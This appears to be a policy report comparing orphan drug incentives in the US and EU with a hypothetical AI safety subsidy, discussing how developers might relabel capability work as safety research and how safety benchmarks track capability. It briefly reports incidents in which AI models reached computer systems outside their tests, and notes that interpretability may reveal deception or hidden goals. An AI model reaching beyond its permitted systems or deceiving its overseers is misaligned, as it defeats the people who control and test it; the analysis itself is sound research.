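| Authorised without orphan status | 308 (38%) | 178 (50%) | 130 (28%) |
| Not authorised | 271 (33%) | 86 (24%) | 185 (40%) |

Cancer drugs were more likely than other drugs to reach the European market, but only a third of the cancer uses that reached it had orphan status, compared with 53% of other uses. Ding and colleagues point to Europe's requirement of significant benefit and its stricter treatment of biomarkers. They note that the EU tightened its guidance on both in 2016 and hardly any recent European designations have been based on a biomarker subset.

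Keytruda had more American orphan approvals than any other drug in the study (nine according to the paper's text, 14 according to a figure caption). Europe authorised it for 11 uses, none with orphan status.

The 38% includes uses for which the company withdrew its designation or never requested one, so it is not a refusal rate. Europe also requires separate authorisations for a drug's orphan and common uses, so a company adding a rare cancer to a best-seller may find it simpler to do without orphan status. The data did not consistently include regulators' reasons, so the study cannot show how many of the 308 were subsets that failed the European test.

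Drugs from small companies (annual drug sales under $1 billion) had 71% lower odds of European authorisation than drugs from large companies (sales above $10 billion). But among authorised drugs, those from small companies had almost three times the odds of having orphan status.

These findings do not establish cause. The main analysis examined one factor at a time, and large companies held three-quarters of the cancer approvals, so the apparent effect of company size may partly reflect whether a drug treated cancer. The drugs may also have differed in ways the study did not measure, such as the strength of their evidence or the existing treatments they had to improve on.

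### What Europe gives up

The EMA refused only nine of the 271 uses without authorisation in Europe, fewer than one would expect if strict conditions were keeping drugs out. Companies withdrew applications for another 11, 19 uses had lost their authorisation or had it suspended, and 30 gained authorisation after the study period. Ding and colleagues conclude that companies probably never submitted applications for the remaining 202 (75%).

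The paper's explanation is mainly commercial. European governments hold prices down, and a company has to negotiate payment country by country, which may not be worthwhile for a very small group of patients. Small firms also have less money and experience for this process. The paper concludes that orphan incentives are not the main reason companies launch a drug in Europe, so adjusting them is unlikely to bring in many more drugs.

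*Making Sure That Orphan Incentives Tip the Right Way in Europe* (Horgan, Koeva-Balabanova et al., 2022), whose authors include employees of Novartis and Merck, argues that narrower eligibility would deter investment. It describes most orphan projects as marginal even with the incentives, and cites an economic model in which more than half of the orphan drugs developed from 2000 to 2017 would not have been viable without the European law. It also rejects the charge of "salami slicing", arguing that biomarkers reflect a better understanding of cancer and that patients usually need several successive drugs before a disease is under control.

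Both claims could be true, because they concern different decisions. By the time a company considers a European launch, it has paid for most of the research, often with help from the American tax credit and in the hope of charging American prices. Ding and colleagues studied only drugs that had won FDA approval, so their data could not include drugs that nobody developed because the expected reward was too small.

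Another possible explanation for the finding on small companies is that they seek authorisation in Europe mostly when they expect to get orphan status. This would produce the pattern in the study, with few authorisations but a high share of orphan status among them. The incentive would then matter a great deal to those companies.

The evidence is clearer for large companies, which brought many cancer drugs to Europe without orphan status. Europe seems to have given up little by withholding that status for those drugs. Even the model that Horgan and colleagues cite implies that a large minority of orphan drugs would have been viable without the European law. But the United States kept offering rewards while Europe withheld them, so Europe's experience does not show how much research would disappear if both were equally strict.

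### The 2026 reform

The European Commission proposed a reform of EU drug laws in 2023, and negotiators agreed on it in December 2025. EU governments adopted it in September 2026, according to The Brussels Times' *New EU medicine rules promise access boost but raise industry tensions* (2026). Euronews' *European Parliament approves new EU medicines rules. What happens next?* (2026) reported that Parliament approved it on 25 November. The reform enters into force on 23 December 2026, according to RAPS's *EU’s new pharmaceutical legislation to enter into force this month* (2026). The new orphan rules generally apply from late December 2028.

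The reform keeps the limit of five in 10,000, the significant benefit requirement and the check at authorisation. It changes the length of exclusivity, as the final compromise text in the Council of the European Union's *Regulation laying down Union procedures for the authorisation and supervision* (2026) sets out:

- nine years for most orphan drugs;
- 11 years for a "breakthrough" drug, which must reduce illness or deaths in a disease for which the EU has authorised no other drug;
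- four years for a drug whose application relies on published evidence about a long-established use.

The larger change is to serial designation. A company will have a single period of exclusivity for all the orphan uses of an active substance, starting with the first orphan authorisation. It can add one year by winning authorisation for a different rare disease at least two years before the period ends, and can do this twice, for a maximum of 13 years. The aim is "No evergreening", according to *A new pharmaceutical framework for Europe* (2026), a presentation by DG SANTE, the Commission's health department.

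Suppose regulators approve an ordinary orphan drug for one rare disease in 2030, a second in 2034 and a third in 2036. The table shows when exclusivity would end for each.

| Approval | United States | Europe, old rules | Europe, new rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| First disease, 2030 | 2037 | 2040 | 2041 |
| Second disease, 2034 | 2041 | 2044 | 2041 |
| Third disease, 2036 | 2043 | 2046 | 2041 |

The last exclusivity ends five years earlier than under the old European rules, but exclusivity for the first disease lasts a year longer. If sales for the first disease are €500 million a year, a company might now run a small trial in a second one mainly to protect those sales for another year. The limit of two extensions restricts how often this can happen, and approvals for further groups of patients with the same disease bring no extra exclusivity. In the United States, Velcade received three exclusivity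 periods through such same-disease approvals.

The new rule also gives companies less reason to study an older orphan drug in another disease. A use authorised in the eighth year of a nine-year exclusivity period gets about one year of exclusivity and comes too late to earn an extension. A best-seller that has never had an orphan use has an advantage, because its exclusivity period starts only when it gets its first orphan authorisation.

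Other changes make exclusivity less valuable or harder to extend. Regulators will be able to process rival applications during the last two years of exclusivity, so competitors can enter as soon as it expires. A company can lose its right to an extension if it does not supply the drug to a member state that asks for it. According to Crowell & Moring, a company keeps the old ten years for a first orphan application submitted before the new rules apply, but later applications for the same substance come under the single period.

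The reform also removes profitability from the European conditions. Under the 2000 law, a company could qualify by showing that sales would not cover its investment, and regulators could shorten exclusivity for a drug that proved sufficiently profitable. The reform drops both provisions, according to DG SANTE's presentation.

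## Proposed reforms and their costs

In 2026 the European Union voted to remove profitability from its conditions for orphan status, but several American critics want Congress to restore a profitability condition in the United States. Others would keep the 200,000-patient limit but change how the FDA counts patients, reduce the rewards for later uses of a drug, or take rewards back from drugs that sell well. Congress has debated versions of several of these ideas since 1990 without enacting them. In 2017 it instead halved the tax credit for all orphan drugs.

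### Stricter conditions for designation

The FDA could add up the patients in all of a drug's orphan uses and refuse further designations once the total passed 200,000. Researchers at Johns Hopkins University made a similar proposal, arguing that a company should lose the incentives if its drug exceeds the patient limit or has strong economic potential (Mezher 2015, *Johns Hopkins Researchers Call for Orphan Drug Reform*).

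Counting patients across all of a drug's orphan uses toward a single 200,000-patient limit would restrict repeated orphan designations for drugs like Humira, Avastin and Revlimid, whose combined orphan uses already exceed that number. It would not affect a company that splits one common disease once, or a drug like alglucerase that sells at a high price to very few patients. It would also make the reward depend on the order in which a company runs its trials. If a drug's first two orphan uses covered 190,000 patients, a trial in a third disease with 15,000 patients would earn no reward, although the same trial would have earned the full reward if the company had run it first.

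Kesselheim and colleagues suggested a pooled count of everyone with the same mutation. This would stop a company from collecting orphan incentives for a common mutation by seeking approval for one cancer after another, because the first count would include patients the company had not yet studied. But it suits only drugs that act on something most people lack. Humira blocks an inflammatory protein that everyone makes, so the FDA would need another way to decide whom to count. A pooled count could also discourage useful trials. A drug that shrinks tumours with a given mutation in one organ may fail in another, so companies have to test it in each cancer. If the mutation was common overall, they would lose the incentives for those trials.

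Herder would drop the patient limit and have the FDA judge whether companies are neglecting a group of patients. Testimony from a January 1992 Senate hearing, published by Knowledge Ecology International (1992), included a similar call for means testing and detailed financial disclosure. Unlike a patient count, means testing could exclude a drug with few patients and a very high price, such as growth hormone. Eli Lilly told the FDA in 1987 that Genentech's version might have 15,000 patients and $150 million in sales, and that Genentech could expect to recover its costs.

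As a rival, Lilly had a reason to supply that estimate, but the FDA could not count on such a rival for every drug. Bagley and colleagues think the agency could forecast a drug's market with economic models and insurers' data. The agency would need new legal powers and more staff, and companies would be tempted to overstate their costs or understate their expected sales. Companies barely responded to the Act in 1983, when it had a similar test, so a new one could deter research into rare diseases generally.

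### Smaller rewards for later uses

The tax credit attracted attention as its cost grew. GAO found that inflation-adjusted claims rose from about $280 million in 2005 to $1.5 billion in 2014 (Brennan 2017, *House and Senate Pass Tax Overhaul*). In 2017 the House voted to abolish the credit. Abolishing it would have saved about $54 billion over ten years (RAPS).

Brennan (2017) reported in *Senate Tax Plan Seeks to Reform, Rather Than Repeal, Orphan Drug Tax* that an early Senate plan would have restricted the credit only for drugs that the FDA had already approved for a disease with more than 200,000 patients. Families objected to any cut. One parent told KFF Health News that Congress was sending a message "that my child's life does not matter". The final law instead set the credit at 25% for every orphan use, which was expected to save $32.5 billion.

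The selective plan would have affected Humira and Crestor, which were on the mass market first, but not Botox and Rituxan, which started as rare-disease drugs. The uniform cut affected all four, as well as drugs for very rare diseases that companies might not develop without help.

In 2021, House Democrats tried to use President Biden's Build Back Better bill to limit the credit to a drug's first approved orphan use. Lloyd Doggett, who chaired the health subcommittee, told colleagues that companies had repeatedly abused the credit (Inside Health Policy). NORD called the provision "misguided". In a joint letter to the Senate, it and other patient groups predicted a "devastating impact" on orphan drug development (NORD, 2022). The House passed the limit, but Congress dropped it before the bill became the Inflation Reduction Act.

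The 2021 limit would have reduced the credits for a drug like Imbruvica, which has 13 designations. But it counted only orphan uses, so the maker of an established best-seller could still have claimed the credit for the drug's first rare disease. A small company whose drug treated only rare diseases would have lost the credit for the drug's second disease. The 2017 Senate plan was better aimed at drugs whose sales could pay for their trials.

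Congress could also allow each drug only one period of exclusivity, as Europe will from late 2028. This would end successive periods like Velcade's three, which the February 2026 amendment still allows. It would probably save less than the exclusivity dates suggest, because generics can already use label carve-outs to omit the protected use. It would not affect the tax credit. The change would most hurt companies selling older drugs without patents, for which exclusivity may be the only protection for sales from a new use.

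The Johns Hopkins researchers suggested three levels of benefit, for diseases with fewer than 20,000 patients, 20,000 to 100,000, and 100,000 to 200,000. This could direct more money to the rarest diseases, where Yin found that the Act had done least to produce a lasting flow of new drugs. However, each new threshold would give companies a reason to define a patient group just small enough to fall below it. A company that splits a disease now does best with a group of close to 200,000 patients, but with tiers it might do better with 19,000.

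Bagley and colleagues think the current rewards are too large for many drugs already on the market, so Congress could give smaller benefits to partial orphan drugs. A company could avoid the reduction by studying the rare disease first.

### Taking rewards back after a drug succeeds

Before approval, the FDA can't tell whether a company secretly expects a larger market. Bagley and colleagues therefore see a case for recovering the reward later, once sales show that it was unnecessary. A similar idea was proposed before the Act passed. According to testimony published by Knowledge Ecology International, a 1980 bill from Representative Elizabeth Holtzman would have let the government require repayment of its aid if a drug proved particularly profitable.

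#### The 1990 veto

The drug company Lyphomed obtained orphan status for aerosol pentamidine, which treats a pneumonia common in AIDS patients, when doctors had identified few people with AIDS. As the epidemic grew, other companies wanted to sell cheaper versions, but exclusivity kept them out (Mikami). In 1990 Congress passed amendments that would have ended a drug's exclusivity once its disease had more than 200,000 patients. They would also have let companies share exclusivity if they proved they had developed the same drug simultaneously.

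President George H. W. Bush vetoed the bill that November. In a memorandum published by the George H.W. Bush Presidential Library (1990), he argued that companies invested in orphan drugs because they could count on seven years of exclusivity. Under the bill, that period would depend on how quickly the number of patients grew and whether rivals filed claims. He also objected to applying the patient limit to drugs already on the market.

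Congress could have exempted existing drugs from the bill's limit of 200,000 patients, but any limit on patient growth makes the reward for new drugs less certain. The bill would have opened pentamidine to competition once more than 200,000 people had AIDS, but it would not have affected growth hormone, which had 15,000 patients. Companies would have had less reason to study diseases with just under 200,000 patients, especially with drugs that prolong life, because surviving patients add to the count.

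#### The 1992 hearing

The next bill, S. 2060, based its limit on sales rather than patient numbers, and would have ended exclusivity once a drug's total sales passed $200 million. Pink Sheet reported on a Senate hearing about the bill on 3 March 1992.

FDA Commissioner David Kessler testified that the Bush administration strongly opposed the bill because weaker exclusivity would discourage research. Senator Orrin Hatch argued that Congress should deal with drug prices through wider health care reform. The Pharmaceutical Manufacturers Association said that more than half of its member companies would consider a sales limit reason enough not to pursue orphan drugs.

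Abbey Meyers, by then head of NORD, supported the bill, as did one of the two biotechnology trade associations that testified. That association's president argued that companies would have brought most orphan drugs to market without the incentives. Robert Dresing of the Cystic Fibrosis Foundation disagreed, saying that companies needed the prospect of a profit. He had warned members in a memo that the changes would "completely destroy hope of a cure", but had testified in January that no company had told him it would stop cystic fibrosis research.

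Much of the argument was about how generous the $200 million limit was. Representative Gerry Studds, who sponsored the House version, calculated that it allowed a company about $28 million a year in sales for seven years, enough to rank among the country's 100 best-selling drugs. Stephen Duzan, chairman of the biotechnology company Immunex, pointed to multiple sclerosis, which then had 185,000 patients. A $1,000-a-year treatment would reach the limit in about a year.

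Under a fixed sales limit, a moderately priced drug for a few thousand patients would keep its full seven years of exclusivity, but a drug for one of the less rare diseases would lose most of its protection, regardless of what either cost to develop. A limit tied to development costs would be fairer, but the FDA would have to inspect companies' accounts.

The industry survey is weak evidence because the companies had an interest in the answer. Senator Howard Metzenbaum, a co-sponsor, replied that companies had flooded the FDA with orphan applications while Congress was debating the 1990 bill. Such a rush suggests that they wanted to secure the old terms, but it doesn't show that they would have done the same research under new ones. S. 2060 died without a vote.

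#### Repaying the tax credit

Yin's repayment rule for large off-label sales would discourage artificial splitting. It could have applied to the pain patch Lidoderm and the sleep-disorder drug modafinil, which earned 82.3% and 87.8% of their revenue from off-label use, according to Mezher. The rule would not cover Humira, whose common uses are on its label, unless the government also counted sales for approved uses. Yin acknowledged that a fee would also discourage companies from developing drugs for uses nobody had considered.

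*The Prevalence and Cost of Unapproved Uses of Top-Selling Orphan Drugs* (Kesselheim et al., 2012) similarly suggests that when off-label use becomes widespread, the government could either end exclusivity or recover its investment.

Bagley and colleagues prefer recovering the tax credit to ending exclusivity when sales pass some level, because a generic company could not predict when that would happen and might not have a competing product ready. They cite Japan, where companies repay research subsidies for orphan drugs with annual sales above 100 million yen (less than $1 million at recent exchange rates). However, a company could avoid repayment by assigning unrelated costs to a drug to make it look less profitable.

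### One drug under three reforms

Suppose the FDA approves a drug for three rare diseases: A, with 60,000 patients, in 2030; B, with 90,000, in 2033; and C, with 80,000, in 2036. The company spends $100 million, $60 million and $40 million on the respective trials, and claims a 25% tax credit on each amount. In 2039 the FDA also approves the drug for a common disease. Two years later, total sales reach the level that would trigger a repayment rule.

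| Rule | Tax credits kept | Exclusivity kept |
|---|---|---|
| Current law | $50 million | A to 2037, B to 2040, C to 2043 |
| Combined patient count | $40 million | A to 2037, B to 2040 |
| Credit for the first orphan use only | $25 million | A to 2037, B to 2040, C to 2043 |
| Repayment after large sales | $50 million until 2041, then none | A to 2037, B to 2040, C to 2043 |

The combined count excludes C because the three rare diseases together have 230,000 patients. The common use makes a difference only under the repayment rule, even if it earns more than A, B and C together. That rule costs the company less than the table suggests. If the company claimed the $25 million credit for A in 2028 and repaid it without interest in 2041, the repayment would be worth about $7 million in 2028, at a discount rate of 10% a year.

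The reforms also affect whether the company runs the trial in C. Suppose it expects approval for C to bring in $32 million, after allowing for the chance that the trial fails. The trial costs $40 million, or $30 million after the credit. The company would therefore run it under current law, but not under either of the first two reforms, which would deny it the credit.

Under the repayment rule, whether the company runs the trial depends on how likely it thinks the common use is. If it is certain it will have to return the $10 million credit seven years later, the trial effectively costs about $35 million, and the company cancels it. If it sees only a one in four chance of having to repay it, the trial effectively costs about $31 million, and the company runs it.

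Bagley and colleagues argue that a well-run repayment rule should not affect investment, because it recovers only windfall profits. That holds for a drug with one use. But in this example, the company would have to repay the credit for C if the drug succeeded in the common disease, even if C had earned the company nothing. Congress could base repayment on sales for each disease separately, but insurance claims often do not show why a doctor prescribed a drug.

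### Whether companies would abandon a second disease

Patient groups and drug companies fear that many trials, like the one in C, would never be run. NORD's *With the Build Back Better Act, Congress Threatens Progress for Americans* points out that one drug often works in several rare diseases, and that each approval gives patients and doctors confidence in using it. If a company loses the benefits for a second disease, it may never test whether the drug works there.

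This is a serious objection to the 2021 limit, but it applies less to reforms aimed at drugs with large sales. NORD itself supported the 1992 bill, which would have left exclusivity intact until a drug had earned $200 million.

Second uses are fairly common. BioSpace's *IRA Leaves Orphan Drugs Stranded Even as Regulators Promise Progress* reports that 63 of 280 orphan drugs approved from 2003 to 2022 gained one further use. It also describes a study by the industry-funded National Pharmaceutical Council, which found that 48% fewer drugs gained a second designation after the 2022 Medicare rule penalising second designations became law, while first designations stayed about the same.

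A general downturn in research would probably have reduced both, so companies seem to have responded to the law, though perhaps only by delaying designations. For a drug that sells well to Medicare patients, losing the tax credit should have a smaller effect than losing the exemption.

The 2017 cut is a more direct test of the credit. In *The Association Between the Orphan Drug Tax Credit Reduction and the Orphan Drug Pipeline*, a master's thesis at Emory University, Yang (2022) compared 7,261 trials in rare cancers with 9,944 in common cancers, all begun between 2010 and 2019. After the cut, the average number of rare-cancer trials per year rose by 22%, from 696 to 849, while the number for common cancers rose by 20%. After adjusting for differences between the trials, Yang estimated a small relative fall for rare cancers, but it could easily be due to chance (p = 0.35).

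Companies did not help fund 44% of the rare-cancer trials, so the credit was irrelevant to those. In Yang's averages, trials funded by companies alone rose 38% for rare cancers and 23% for common ones, the opposite of what one would expect if the cut had done serious damage.

But Yang had only two years of data after the cut, and companies had probably planned many of the trials in that period before it. The same law lowered the main corporate tax rate from 35% to 21%, which may also have affected research. Some of the common-cancer trials were probably for biomarker subsets that also qualified for the credit, which would hide part of any effect. Cancer drugs also sell at high prices, so their makers may need the credit less than companies working on other rare diseases. The thesis is good evidence against a sudden collapse in rare-cancer research, but it doesn't rule out a modest loss, especially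 outside cancer.

Ernst & Young, working with the industry trade association BIO, estimated that 67 orphan drugs, or about a third, would not exist without the credit, according to RAPS. Even if that estimate is right, companies would have developed the other two-thirds anyway.

The value of a second use also varies. Bagley and colleagues used insurance claims to see whether Humira's orphan approvals changed how much patients used it. Spending on Humira for children with arthritis or Crohn's disease hardly changed, perhaps because doctors were already prescribing it off-label. The trials may still have taught doctors something about doses and risks. For the skin disease hidradenitis suppurativa, spending on the drug in the claims data rose from $1.75 million in the year before approval to more than $10 million in the year after. But AbbVie studied this use with little help from the tax credit,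 because the orphan designation came so late.

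## How AI developers could claim general work as safety research

AI developers can profit from relabelling ordinary work as safety research only if a government pays for safety research. As of late 2026, the United States appears to have no large tax credit or grant programme for such research, though smaller schemes or programmes in other countries may exist. Developers can claim general research credits, but those do not depend on whether the work concerns safety. Most of what follows is therefore a prediction of how developers would respond to a safety subsidy, meaning a tax credit, grant or other public reward for AI safety research or safeguards.

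### American safety policy in 2025 and 2026

According to the summary in AGORA's *2025 AI Action Plan*, the Trump administration's July 2025 plan prioritizes some safety research, including evaluations and interpretability (research into how a model produces its answers), alongside AI research in general. Listing research as a priority does not entitle any developer to a payment.

An executive order issued with the plan used government purchasing instead. It told federal agencies to buy only language models that prioritise accuracy, objectivity and ideological neutrality, according to Akin Gump's *White House Issues Long-Awaited AI Action Plan and Accompanying Executive Orders*. The order sets a condition of sale rather than rewarding safety work, and developers already have commercial reasons to make their models accurate.

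Congress has concentrated on public bodies and regulation. In June 2026, a House committee advanced a bill to authorise funding for the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the federal AI standards office (Roll Call, *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science*, 2026). That money would go to the government's own experts. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) describes three more ambitious bills that were before Congress in December. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department to evaluate advanced models, and would let the government block dangerous ones.

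The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which six AI companies signed on 29 September 2026, comes closest to an official description of safety work. ("Super intelligence" is the administration's name for AI.) *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) lists the accord's four layers: internal controls on models, an internal team to check the controls, an external auditor, and a committee of the company's board. The controls should cover cybersecurity, biological and chemical threats, and models that break into computer systems.

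In December, the AI companies agreed to form an internal team and hire an auditor "to monitor model safety" by the end of the month (The Jerusalem Post, *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*). The team's job is to make sure that the controls "are operating as intended" and that the company fixes any problems (Free Press Journal, *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety*, 2026). The pledges are voluntary, and the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work (Stan, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, 2026).

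These passages give the team a task but don't set a minimum size or budget or list the activities that count. A company could probably meet the commitment by calling the people who already test and secure its models its safety team. That costs taxpayers nothing now, but if Congress later offered a credit for the cost of safety teams, the company could claim those people's salaries.

### Three orphan drug practices and their AI counterparts

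The AI equivalent of disease splitting would be labelling part of general model training as a separate safety project. In *Safetywashing*, Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) use the title word for presenting improvements in what a model can do as improvements in its safety. They suggest that researchers may frame their work as safety research to appeal to grantmakers, that companies do it for public relations, and that people tend to accept anything from a well-known safety team as safety research. This supports the AI half of the comparison, but the link to orphan drugs is an inference. They also don't count cases or estimate costs, whereas Yin estimates that relabelling made up about a tenth of the trials the Orphan Drug Act induced.

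Carving out a project should also be cheaper than splitting a disease, because the developer gives up no sales. It can describe part of a training run as a safety project and still sell the whole model. If s is the credit rate, C is the cost the developer can describe as safety work and k is the cost of preparing the claim, relabelling pays whenever

sC > k.

With a 25% credit and $2 million of paperwork, any project that costs more than $8 million is worth claiming.

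Suppose a developer already spends $200 million on work that it could describe as safety research, and the credit persuades it to spend another $20 million on new safety research. It claims 25% of the full $220 million, or $55 million. The government therefore pays $2.75 for each additional dollar of safety research.

The AI equivalent of serial designation would be claiming one system under several safety headings. For example, a filter that blocks questions about making weapons could count as misuse prevention, monitoring or robustness. This prediction is not based on a published example of such a claim. The AI version could be worse than the drug version in one way, because a drug company normally has to run a new trial for each disease, whereas a developer could submit the same filter each time. If a programme had four headings, each with a 25% credit, and no rule against overlapping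 claims, a developer that claimed a $10 million filter under all four would recover its full cost.

Congress could also attach legal privileges to a safety label, as it did when it exempted orphan-designated drugs from hospital discounts and Medicare negotiation. This too is an inference. A House draft in June 2026 proposed overriding state AI laws for three years (Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026)). Developers might value that kind of protection, and a later law could reserve it for companies with an approved safety programme. Or it could promise those companies faster approval under a licensing system like the one in the MONITOR Act, one of the three December bills. Either privilege might be worth more than a tax credit to a company with billions of dollars in sales, and would give even developers that did not need help with research costs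 a reason to seek the label.

### Work that improves both safety and sales

Relabelling is hard to detect when one activity produces two benefits, which economists call joint products. The table gives five examples from AI development. The commercial uses and claimable costs it lists are inferences, since no subsidy has yet defined them.

| Work | Use for safety | Commercial use | Costs a developer could claim |
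|---|---|---|---|
| Training on human preferences | Teaches a model to refuse dangerous requests | Makes its answers more helpful | Raters, staff and computing |
| Interpretability | May reveal deception or hidden goals | Helps engineers find and fix faults | Researchers and computing |
| Robustness | Resists attempts to get past safeguards | Copes with typing errors and unusual requests | Simulated attacks and further training |
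| Evaluation | Finds dangerous abilities before release | Shows which version of a product works best | Test design, computing and auditors' fees |
| Security | Stops criminals or hostile states from stealing a model | Protects a trade secret from competitors | Security staff, equipment and monitoring |

In preference training, people compare a model's answers and the developer trains the model to give answers like the ones they prefer. Suppose a company pays $40 million for a million comparisons, of which 50,000 involve dangerous requests. If it claims only the $2 million cost of those, a 25% credit is worth $500,000. If it calls all the comparisons alignment, the usual term for making a model do what people want, the credit is worth $10 million. The company could defend the larger claim, because a model that misunderstands ordinary instructions may also misunderstand important ones.

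Interpretability costs are harder to divide between safety and general work. A method for tracing why a model gave a wrong answer might uncover an attempt to deceive the user or a gap in the model's training data. Researchers often cannot know in advance which they will find, and the work costs the same either way.

Evaluation has a similar problem. GPQA, a set of very hard science questions, was partly meant for experiments in scalable oversight, the study of how people could supervise AI systems that know more than they do. A company could use the same questions to test whether its new model was better at science and call this oversight research.

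A developer has an obvious reason to secure a model that cost a great deal to train. It also has a reason to stop its models from hacking, as the accord requires, because few customers would want a product that might hack them. Mascellino reports that Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI had all disclosed incidents in which models reached systems outside their tests.

### How closely safety scores follow capability

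Ren and colleagues tried to separate safety from general ability by measurement. Their main results come from 26 chat models, including versions of Llama 3 and Mixtral. These models are now old, so the figures are best treated as historical.

They began with each model's scores on 12 capability benchmarks, which are standard tests of skills such as mathematics and reading. They put the scores on a common scale and found the weighted combination that best captured the differences between models. This combination accounted for about 71% of the variation, and they used it as each model's capability score.

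The researchers then ranked the models by capability and by their scores on each safety benchmark, with higher scores always meaning safer models. The correlation between the two rankings is 100% if the order is identical and −100% if it is reversed. Capability benchmarks correlated with one another at 67.5% on average, so a safety benchmark with a similar correlation to capability measures little that is distinct from it. The researchers treated correlations under 40% as low.

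| What the benchmark tests | Benchmark | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| Knowledge of everyday ethics | ETHICS | 82.2% |
| Avoiding common misconceptions | TruthfulQA | 81.2% |
| Quality of conversation | MT-Bench | 78.7% |
| Science questions used in oversight research | GPQA | 77.7% |
| Coping with typing errors and reworded text | AdvGLUE | 65.5% |
| Which of two answers users prefer | Chatbot Arena | 62.1% |
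| Equal treatment in decisions about people | Discrim-Eval | 33.2% |
| Resisting prompts people wrote to defeat safeguards | Human Jailbreaks | −31.4% |
| Not echoing the user's opinion | Sycophancy | −66.8% |
| Lacking knowledge useful for biological weapons | WMDP | −87.5% |

About half of the safety benchmarks tracked capability closely, and the name of a benchmark's research field was a poor guide to whether it did. More capable models did better on AdvGLUE and somewhat worse on the jailbreak test, but a subsidy for "robustness" would cover both because both measure it.

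A developer that measures calibration with the Brier score could report better "calibration" after simply training a more accurate model. A well-calibrated model is right as often as its stated confidence implies. The Brier score, a common measure, combines calibration with accuracy, and lower is better. A hypothetical model that is right 60% of the time and always states 60% confidence is perfectly calibrated, but its Brier score is 0.24. Another that is right 90% of the time but always states 99% confidence is overconfident, yet it scores about 0.10. Across the chat models, the Brier score had a 95.5% correlation with accuracy, compared with 20.1% for a measure of calibration error alone.

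A safety property that tracks capability will probably improve as developers build better models, which they already have strong reasons to do. Much of the subsidised work on such a property would then have happened without the subsidy, as with the development of human growth hormone. But a high correlation with capability does not prove that any particular project would have gone ahead without public money, and Ren and colleagues acknowledge that a low one does not show that a project is useful. They also left out interpretability, one of the hardest cases, because it had no established benchmarks, so their method could not assess it.

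### Objections and later tests

Readers of *The Bitter Lesson for AI Safety Research*, an online summary of the study, questioned what the correlations meant. Newer models tend to be more capable, and their developers may also have done more safety work on them, so capability and safety could rise together even if neither caused the other. One reader added that a company could lower a benchmark's correlation with capability by choosing models that had received extra safety training.

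One of the study's co-authors agreed that the correlations did not show causation and depended on the models and benchmarks chosen, and thought the method worked best on models trained in similar ways. The co-author still defended the correlations as a practical starting point for finding safety problems that better models will not solve. That defence is reasonable for a researcher choosing a topic, but it is weaker if millions of dollars depend on the result.

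In *Safety, or Just Capability?*, Wang, Han and colleagues (2026) later tested up to 22 models released in 2024 and 2025 on four safety benchmarks for AI agents, which are models that carry out tasks with software tools. In one benchmark, R-Judge, a model judges whether records of an agent's actions are unsafe. Scores for recognising safe records as safe had a correlation of 0.85 with scores on a general-knowledge test across the first nine models, but only 0.16 across 20. A programme that relied on the first nine would have wrongly concluded that this part of R-Judge closely tracks general knowledge.

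R-Judge's main score, F1, is also easy to exploit. If a share p of the records are unsafe, a model that always answers "unsafe" scores 2p/(1 + p). With p at 52.7%, it scores 0.69, which beats five of the 21 models that Wang and colleagues could score. All five could tell some safe records from unsafe ones.

The benchmarks also ranked different models as safest. Llama-3.1-8B, a small model, ranked first of 18 on AgentHarm, which measures how much of a harmful task an agent completes, but last at recognising safe records in R-Judge. AgentHarm's score doesn't distinguish between refusing a harmful task and failing at it, so a weak model can look safe. Wang and colleagues do not regard the different rankings as a fault, because the benchmarks test different behaviour. Under a subsidy, though, a developer could choose the test on which its model did best.

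*What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (Desai, Truong and colleagues, 2026) found the same problem on a larger scale, across 53 models and 56 benchmarks, 39 of them for safety. Benchmarks that were supposed to measure the same safety concept often ranked models quite differently.

Ren and colleagues and Desai and colleagues both single out BBQ, a test of social bias. Some of its questions give enough information to work out the answer, so they mainly test reading and reasoning. In their 2024 study, Ren and colleagues found that scores on these questions had a 76.8% correlation with capability, and they criticised Google DeepMind for reporting the scores as a safety result. Desai and colleagues found that BBQ's accuracy score still tracked reasoning more closely than other bias tests. BBQ is often the only measure of bias that companies report for new models.

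### Where the comparison with orphan drugs fails

Safety has no equivalent of a patient count, so an official reviewing a claim would have no independent number to check it against. The correlation with capability is the closest substitute, but it changes depending on which models are sampled. This probably makes it easier to relabel general work as safety research than to relabel a common disease as a rare one.

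A tax credit for safety would not give a developer a monopoly, since any number of AI companies could claim it for similar research. The dispute over stacked exclusivity therefore has no direct counterpart for such a credit. A developer that claimed the credit several times for one system would cost the government money but would not keep competitors out, unless Congress added privileges that excluded them.

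The larger difference is that the government may want safety research to have spillovers, or benefits for ordinary products. When a company sells an orphan drug widely for common diseases, critics take this as a sign that the company did not need the reward. But if a method for preventing deception also makes a model more reliable, developers will adopt it without being forced to, and the public will be safer. If the government adopted a test like the FDA's for orphan subsets and required safety work to be useless for products, it would exclude much of the most valuable research.

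Successful safety research could look like capability research. *The Bitter Lesson for AI Safety Research* describes the ideal as training methods that make as many safety properties as possible improve along with capability. If every developer adopted such a method, the correlations between those properties and capability would rise. A government that treated a high correlation as evidence of relabelling would then penalise the research that had worked best.

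However, relabelling could do more harm in AI than in medicine. When a drug company collects a credit for a trial it would have run anyway, the main loss is public money. A safety subsidy that paid for general training could speed up the development of more capable models. The WMDP results suggest that such models have more knowledge that would help someone make a weapon. *Beware safety-washing*, a forum post, adds that misleading safety claims can create a false sense of security and weaken a company's incentive to reduce the harm it causes.

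## Rules that could limit relabelling in an AI safety subsidy

Many governments already subsidise research of every kind, and some companies relabel other spending to claim the money. Economists and tax authorities have measured this relabelling. Their results are the closest guide available to how a safety subsidy might work, although none of them concerns AI.

### Relabelling under general research tax breaks

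China's InnoCom programme cuts profit tax to 15% for companies that spend a large enough share of their revenue on research. From 2008, when the normal tax rate became 25%, the minimum share was 3% for large companies, 4% for medium-sized ones and 6% for small ones. *Notching R&D Investment with Corporate Income Tax Cuts in China* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2021) studied the programme using tax records from about 300,000 manufacturers a year.

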